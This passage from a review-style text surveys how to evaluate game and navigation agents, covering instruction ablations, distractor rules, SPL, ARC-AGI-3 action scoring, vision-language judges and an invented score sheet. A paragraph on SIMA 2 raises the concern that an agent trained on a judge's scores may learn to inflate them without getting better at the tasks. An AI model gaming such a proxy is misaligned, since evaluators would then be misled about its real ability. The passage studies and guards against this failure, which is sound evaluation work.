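Exploration scores tracked success best when they counted things that a later task could use. In the text environments, the checkpoints were chosen because they matter there. In Crafter, entropy tracked achievement with "state" defined to include tools and materials but not position. Area seen was a useful guide to success at some later tasks inside buildings, where a robot that keeps finding new floor will see most of the rooms. None of these results supports using displacement as an exploration score on an open plain.

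Coverage also seems to matter more when the surroundings are unfamiliar. This would explain why task training in *Look Before You Leap* raised success while reducing exploration, even though models that explored more produced more useful notes. An evaluator would then need to know what the agent has already learned before treating low coverage as a fault.

Studies disagree about whether novelty predicts success at tasks. Visit counts gave the best results in large buildings, while information gain, which is also based on counts, was unrelated to achievement in Crafter. This may be because the two measures count different things. A robot has to move to find a new place, but a Crafter player can produce a new combination of state and action by pressing a useless button.

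Two studies differ on what holds language-model agents back. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* attributes their failures to a lack of exploration, while Ju and colleagues found that agents had more trouble with navigation. Both may be right about their own environments, because an agent in a text game can move to the next room with one command, while a Minecraft agent has to steer to its destination and can get lost.

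None of these studies tests whether distance or coverage predicts how well an agent follows an instruction, which is the comparison most relevant to runaway agents. Ramakrishnan and colleagues and *Look Before You Leap* measured coverage when the agent had no task, and Ju and colleagues gave their agents tasks but didn't score coverage. To find out, researchers would have to record distance or coverage while the agent is carrying out an instruction.

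## Evaluations that detect running away and goal-ignoring

An evaluator can detect that an agent ran off by recording its distance while it carries out an instruction. To find out whether the agent would have run off with any other instruction, or with none, the evaluator has to change or remove the instruction and check whether the behaviour changes. This control test is called an *instruction ablation*.

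### Taking the instruction away

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) uses an ablation to test SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent that follows short typed instructions in commercial games and research environments. SIMA sees only the screen, acts through a keyboard and mouse, and learned by imitating recordings of people playing. In some recordings a second person gave the player instructions, and in others the player played freely and instructions were added afterwards. The team trained a second agent on the same kind of recordings with the instructions removed, and also tested it without instructions. This agent could learn what people usually do in each game, but it had no way to know what it was supposed to do at a given moment.

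A version of SIMA that received no instructions succeeded 11% of the time on a set of tasks in *No Man's Sky*, a space survival game. SIMA itself succeeded 34% of the time, and experienced human players 60%. The 11% is an estimate of how often plausible behaviour succeeds without an instruction, and some of it presumably comes from tasks like "walk forward", which a player may do anyway. The other 23 points of SIMA's score depend on the instruction. Abi Raad and colleagues concluded that SIMA was using language and that their tasks were a fair test of whether it did.

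Many tasks would not pass this check. *Shifting the Baseline* (Thomason, Gordon and Bisk, 2019) tried it on three datasets in which an agent moves through a building to follow directions or answer a question. Agents trained on only part of the input, such as the pictures without the words, beat the random or most-common-answer baselines from earlier papers by up to 29 percentage points. An agent could score respectably without ever receiving the directions, because routes through buildings are often predictable. For example, a route that starts in a bedroom nearly always goes out of the door and along the hall. The paper recommends reporting agents with partial input as the baseline, because a random agent is too easy to beat.

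SIMA's ablation mainly tests the tasks, by estimating how many of them a player with no instruction can pass. This gives an upper limit on how much of an agent's score might come from habit. To test a particular agent, the evaluator has to delete or swap the finished agent's instruction. Deleting it needs no new training, but an agent that has never received an empty instruction may behave strangely just because the instruction is empty. Swapping avoids this problem. If an agent takes the treasure just as often when told to collect wood, it isn't using the instruction.

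Retraining takes a lot of compute. Abi Raad and colleagues trained their main agent with three random seeds, but had the resources to train each comparison agent only once. They also looked at two tests that need less compute and don't require the agent to play. One measures how much probability the agent gives to the actions that people took in recordings it hasn't seen. Beyond the most basic skills, this was at best weakly related to how well the agent played. The other shows the agent a still picture with an instruction such as "jump" and checks which key it presses. The results did not reliably predict success on longer tasks.

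### Several instructions from one starting point

An agent can sometimes work out the task from the scene. Abi Raad and colleagues give the example of a kitchen with a knife, a cutting board and a carrot. An agent told to cut the carrot may well do it, but it might have done so without being told, because there is little else to do in the scene. They recommend using scenes that allow many different actions and, ideally, testing several instructions from the same starting state.

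A short calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose an evaluator uses k different instructions from one saved game, and no single attempt can satisfy two of them. An agent that ignores instructions has some fixed chance q₁ of doing what the first one asks, q₂ of doing what the second asks, and so on, whichever it receives. Its average success rate is

(q₁ + q₂ + … + q_k) / k.

The outcomes are mutually exclusive, so the qs add up to at most 1 and their average is at most 1/k. An agent that always cuts the carrot gets a perfect score if that is the only task in the kitchen. If the evaluation also includes instructions to peel the carrot, wash the knife and leave the room, the agent can't average more than 25%.

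The limit holds only if one attempt can't satisfy two instructions. An agent that does everything it can find to do in the kitchen would eventually cut the carrot and wash the knife in the same attempt. If success counts at any time during an attempt, the agent could pass all four tests while ignoring every instruction.

### Stricter rules for success

SIMA's evaluation penalizes agents that ignore their instructions. In the research environments, many tasks include *distractors*, which are objects the agent could interact with but shouldn't. Touching one ends the episode as a failure, even if the agent might have completed the task later. For example, an agent told to "lift the green cube" in a room with four objects might lift them one after another in random order. Given enough time, it would always reach the cube, so it would score 100% if wrong lifts weren't penalized. Under the distractor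 rule, it would pass only when it lifted the cube first, which would happen 25% of the time.

Abi Raad and colleagues asked human judges to apply a similar rule to an agent playing commercial games. Each judge had played the game they were judging for at least 16 hours. The judges had to fail any attempt in which the agent did something irrelevant first, even if it then did as instructed. In some research tasks, the researchers also interrupted the agent partway through with a new goal to see if it would switch.

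These rules detect an agent that reaches its goal only in passing. They are no better than other success rules at detecting one that runs away and never reaches its goal, since any success rule would fail that agent. Their main drawback is that they require extra setup and a lot of watching by the human judges.

*SIMA 2* made three more changes. First, the programs that detect on-screen text originally counted a success as soon as the text appeared, but the text now has to stay on screen for several seconds in tasks where that makes sense. An agent that opens and closes one menu after another will eventually open the right one, but it won't stay in it. Second, some tasks limit how many actions the agent may take after finishing. Third, *SIMA 2* uses a much larger set of chained tasks, in which the agent gets each instruction only after completing the previous one and has to complete the whole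 chain.

An agent that succeeds by luck is unlikely to finish a chain of steps. If each step has an independent 80% chance of success, an agent finishes a chain of three 51% of the time. At 20% per step, it finishes 0.8% of the time. An agent that runs off after completing the first step also has to find its way back before it can start the second.

SIMA 2's training data partly prepared it for the rule about stopping, because the data included periods after a task ended when the correct action was to do nothing. VPT and STEVE-1 learned mainly from continuous play, so their training data probably included few examples of a player standing still after finishing a task.

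The original SIMA's success rate fell under the new tests. It completed 31% of tasks, compared with 65% for SIMA 2 and 71% for people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025). We don't know how much the stricter rules lowered SIMA's score, because *SIMA 2* also used more environments and more complex instructions. *SIMA 2* reports that people more often ran out of time, on tasks that sometimes allowed only three seconds, while agents more often failed because they explored poorly. A strict success rule counts both as failures without distinguishing between them.

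### Arriving and stopping

Navigation tests often ask an agent to find a place or an object. Some researchers report how often the agent came near the target at any point, even if it then moved away. This figure is usually called the *oracle success rate*, and it is the success rate the agent would have if someone stopped it at the best moment.

An agent can raise its oracle success rate by wandering. Suppose the evaluator places the target at random in a region, and an agent that ignores the target passes within range of 80% of the region. The agent then has an 80% chance of passing within range of the target, so its oracle success rate equals its coverage. The agent that swept the field in eight passes without opening the chest would therefore score 100%.

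Anderson, Chang and colleagues, in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018), recommended that an agent should have to declare that it has arrived, and that the evaluator should judge it only at that moment. They also proposed a score that takes the route into account, *success weighted by path length* (SPL). Over N attempts,

SPL = (1/N) × the sum of S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ),

where S is 1 if the agent declared its arrival at the target and 0 otherwise, ℓ is the length of the shortest route, and p is the length of the route the agent took. An agent that walks straight to the target and stops scores 1. An agent that reaches a target 10 metres away after walking 200 metres scores 10/200 = 0.05. If it walks the same 200 metres, passes the target and never declares arrival, it scores 0.

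Very different agents can have the same average SPL. An agent that always succeeds but takes a route twice as long as necessary scores 0.5, and so does one that takes the shortest route but fails half the time. The second might be ignoring its goal in every attempt where the target isn't straight ahead. Reporting the success rate alongside SPL distinguishes the two.

The formula also penalizes only distance, so an agent can turn on the spot and look around indefinitely without lowering its score. This is reasonable, because looking around is an easy way to explore. Calculating SPL requires the shortest route, which is easy to compute from a scan of a building but harder to compute in Minecraft, where a player can dig through walls.

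### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, also scores efficiency but it compares the agent with people rather than with the shortest route. Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and has at least six levels. The agent gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that counting actions penalises a system that blindly tries many options.

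ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule for a completed level:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

The human figure is the median number of actions taken by first-time players, or the higher of the two middle values if the number of players is even. An agent that takes as many actions as the median player scores 1 on a level, one that takes twice as many scores 0.25, and one that takes ten times as many scores 0.01. The game score is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number. Unfinished levels score zero, so an agent that skips the last level can't reach 100%.

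Because of the squaring, an agent gains almost nothing by finishing a level with far more actions than people need. In a game of five levels, an agent that plays the first four as efficiently as people and never finishes the fifth gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15 = 66.7%. If it finishes the fifth with ten times as many actions as people, its score rises only to 67.0%. The cap means that two very efficient agents can get the same score even if one uses fewer actions, so *VISTA* (2026), which tests a way of presenting the games to a model as pictures, also reports total actions.

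*ARC-AGI-3* also describes a check of its games against random play. A program pressed buttons at random for up to 1,000,000 steps, and the check required that it not beat any level after the first in each game. An occasional lucky win is acceptable on the first level, which serves as a tutorial.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1%. By November, several were close to the maximum. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* with figures from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. A provider's own adapter also keeps the model's earlier reasoning.

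| Model | Best listed score | Score with the standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Both columns use the same games and scoring rule, so at least for the GPT and Gemini models, most of the difference between the columns must come from what the model can remember. A model that has lost track of what it worked out earlier probably has to use actions to find it out again, and the efficiency score alone doesn't distinguish this from needless wandering.

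With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Frontier models tended either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected a gap in action efficiency to remain between people and AI, even in games the AI solved. Smaller models still mostly fail to understand the games. Inkling 2 Small solved 81.7% of the static puzzles in the earlier ARC-AGI-2, which require no exploration, but scored 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

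To get a human baseline, ARC Prize paid about 500 members of the public $115 each for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they completed. They tried about nine games per session, so each attempt cost roughly $13 before bonuses. That is far less than the $26,098 cost of GPT-6 Astra's best run with the standard harness, but a designer with thousands of Minecraft tasks would have to pay for many sessions.

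ARC-AGI-3 can't detect whether an agent ignores instructions, because it doesn't give any. It tests whether an agent can explore just enough to find the goal and then pursue it. An agent that does this well might still ignore an instruction to do something else.

### Judging quality

A creative task like building a haunted house has no shortest route to compare with, so someone has to look at the result. A ranked rubric like the SkillForge scale helps because it ranks running away lowest before anyone watches a recording. But every task needs its own scale, and people have to apply it.

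A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, can watch the agent instead. *MCU* (Minecraft Universe) has such a model rate recordings of open-ended tasks on several criteria, including progress and efficiency. The model's judgements agreed with people's 91.5% of the time.

A judge that agrees with people on 91.5% of recordings can be useful, but the other 8.5% could matter a great deal. If an agent runs away in 85 of 1,000 recordings, a judge that gets all 85 wrong and the rest right would still reach 91.5% agreement without catching a single runaway. An evaluator who cares about this failure should measure agreement on those recordings separately.

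It also matters whether the judge's errors favour one agent. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their attempts. They still score equally if the judge mistakenly passes and fails attempts equally often for both, but if every error favours the agent that crosses more scenery, that agent appears to succeed 58.5% of the time. More recordings will reduce random error but not this bias. A target of 100% is also unrealistic for the judge, since people disagree about ambiguous attempts.

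*SIMA 2* trained its agent using scores from Gemini, Google's language model, which watched each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The rubric covered task completion and *directedness*, meaning the absence of unnecessary actions. The team adjusted the wording until the scores matched people's preferences on a small set of recordings. They then let the agent practise in ASKA, a Viking survival game it had not seen before, and trained it on its own scored attempts. At first the agent reached 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds it reached 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than experienced players'.

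Once an agent trains on a judge's scores, though, those scores are a proxy metric like any other, and the agent may learn to raise them without getting better at the tasks. The human reference score doesn't rule this out, because the same judge produced it. A second experiment, in which Gemini also chose the tasks, provided a better check. A person guided the resulting agent step by step through the game, and within an hour it built a shelter, getting much further than SIMA 2 had before the extra practice. The agent would not have made this progress if it had only learned to get high scores from the judge.

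Question-answering tasks need a different safeguard, because an agent can answer correctly without having looked. An agent asked for the colour of the sofa might say "grey" from the hallway and often be right. *Beyond the Destination* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2025) presents EXPRESS-Bench, which pairs 2,044 questions with routes through simulated buildings. Its score depends on both the answer and whether what the agent saw supports it, so a correct guess earns less than a correct answer based on observation.

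A simplified version multiplies the agent's accuracy by the share of its correct answers for which it has seen the evidence. An agent that answers 70% of questions correctly but has seen the evidence for only half of those answers scores 35%. Another that answers 50% correctly and has seen the evidence every time scores 50%. This penalizes both an agent that explores too little and one that wanders past the living room and guesses. However, each answer needs another judgement, about what was in view, and a model that makes that judgement can be wrong too.

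### Do strict rules punish necessary search?

An agent that doesn't know where the chest is has to look for it. Rules that penalise detours might therefore score an agent that guesses above one that searches sensibly, and might lead designers to build agents that explore too little.

The human scores provide some evidence for this worry. When Abi Raad and colleagues tested experienced players of *No Man's Sky*, the judges, who weren't told that they were watching people, failed 40% of the attempts. Some players had done something unnecessary first. One who was told to recharge the mining beam opened the starship's menu before recharging it, but clearly hadn't ignored the instruction. When an instruction leaves out necessary steps, as in MineExplorer, a judge who counted making a pickaxe as irrelevant would fail every agent that did the task properly.

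SPL has a related problem because it compares the agent's path with the shortest route, which only a player who knows the map can reliably take. Suppose four 10-metre corridors meet at the start, and the target is at the end of one of them, with nothing to indicate which. The best an agent can do is try them one at a time, returning to the start after each, so its path is equally likely to be 10, 30, 50 or 70 metres long. The corresponding SPL values are 1, 0.33, 0.2 and 0.14, so even a perfect searcher averages 0.42.

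Comparing the agent with first-time players removes most of this penalty, because they had to search too. Four people who each tried the corridors in a different order might walk 10, 30, 50 and 70 metres, so the baseline under ARC Prize's rule would be 50 metres. The same searcher would score 1.15, 1.15, 1 or 0.51, depending on its luck, with an average of 0.95.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that ARC-AGI-3 still penalises unguided exploration quadratically but doesn't penalise thinking between actions. If a typical first-time player needs 20 actions, an agent that takes 10 more to experiment scores 44%. The agent therefore has a reason to learn as much as possible from each action before taking another. GPT-6 Astra's results show that a model can do that and still find out what it needs. But ARC Prize notes that these games have fixed rules and closed-ended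 goals. An agent in Minecraft can't work out what is behind a closed door just by thinking, so it may have to use more of its actions to look.

The objection doesn't apply to rules about what happens after the search is over, such as requiring a success signal to persist, limiting actions after completion and asking the agent to declare its arrival. The distractor rule lets an agent look at anything and walk anywhere, as long as it doesn't touch the wrong object, but it would be unfair in a task where the agent has to open boxes to find out what is inside. The objection does apply to efficiency scores and the rule against irrelevant first actions. Both are safer when the evaluator has people attempt the task first and checks that sensible searches pass.

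### A score sheet for the chest task

The safeguards work best together because each detects failures that another misses. Suppose the chest is 15 blocks from the player by the shortest route, with a barrel next to it as a distractor and trees at the edge of the field. Each agent makes 100 attempts with the instruction "take the treasure from the chest", 100 with no instruction and 100 with "collect wood". An attempt passes the strict rule if the agent takes the treasure without opening the barrel first and then performs at most 20 further actions.

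Two of the five agents are baselines that need no training. One presses keys at random, and the other runs in a straight line. The *looter* takes treasure from chests out of habit. The *searcher* understands the instruction but explores too much. The *follower* does roughly what it is told. The numbers are invented. All but the last three rows come from attempts with the chest instruction.

| Measure | Random | Runner | Looter | Searcher | Follower |
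|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean displacement, in blocks | 3 | 160 | 16 | 60 | 17 |
| Treasure taken at any time | 0% | 0% | 70% | 80% | 72% |
| Strict rule passed | 0% | 0% | 60% | 10% | 64% |
| SPL, counting strict passes only | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Treasure taken with no instruction | 0% | 0% | 68% | 6% | 5% |
| Treasure taken when told to collect wood | 0% | 0% | 69% | 4% | 3% |
| Wood collected when told to collect wood | 0% | 0% | 6% | 50% | 55% |

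The runner ranks first on displacement. The searcher ranks first when treasure taken at any time counts, because it usually reaches the chest eventually. The searcher scores poorly under the strict rule, but the looter is still only four points behind the follower. The looter even beats the follower on SPL, because its successful routes average 16 blocks and the follower's average 20. Only the last three rows show that the looter behaves in nearly the same way whatever the instruction.

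The baselines test the measures before anyone relies on them. If the runner beats a competent agent on some measure, that measure isn't a good proxy for success at this task. If either baseline has a success rate above zero, the evaluator should look at the recordings. The house might lie in the runner's path, in which case a rule that counted coming near the chest as success would pass the runner every time.

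With 100 attempts per condition, chance can easily produce a gap of six or seven points between two rates near 70%. So the looter's two-point gap between attempts with and without the instruction is no evidence that it responds to the instruction. The follower's 67-point gap is far too large to be chance, but its four-point lead over the looter on the strict rule is small enough to be.

The 1,500 attempts last thirty seconds each, for a total of 12.5 hours of play, including five hours for the two baselines. Code can check the player's inventory for the treasure and the wood. If people judged the attempts instead, with five raters per recording as in the SIMA evaluations, they would watch a total of 62.5 hours of video.

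An agent that settled early on a small reward among the trees would be harder to identify. Like the runner, it would rarely take the treasure under any instruction, but its displacement would be low and it would probably do well when told to collect wood. The evaluator could add a few attempts that start inside the house, facing the chest. If the agent takes the treasure when told to and leaves it alone when told to collect wood, it can do the task and responds to the instruction, so it probably never learned to try the door.
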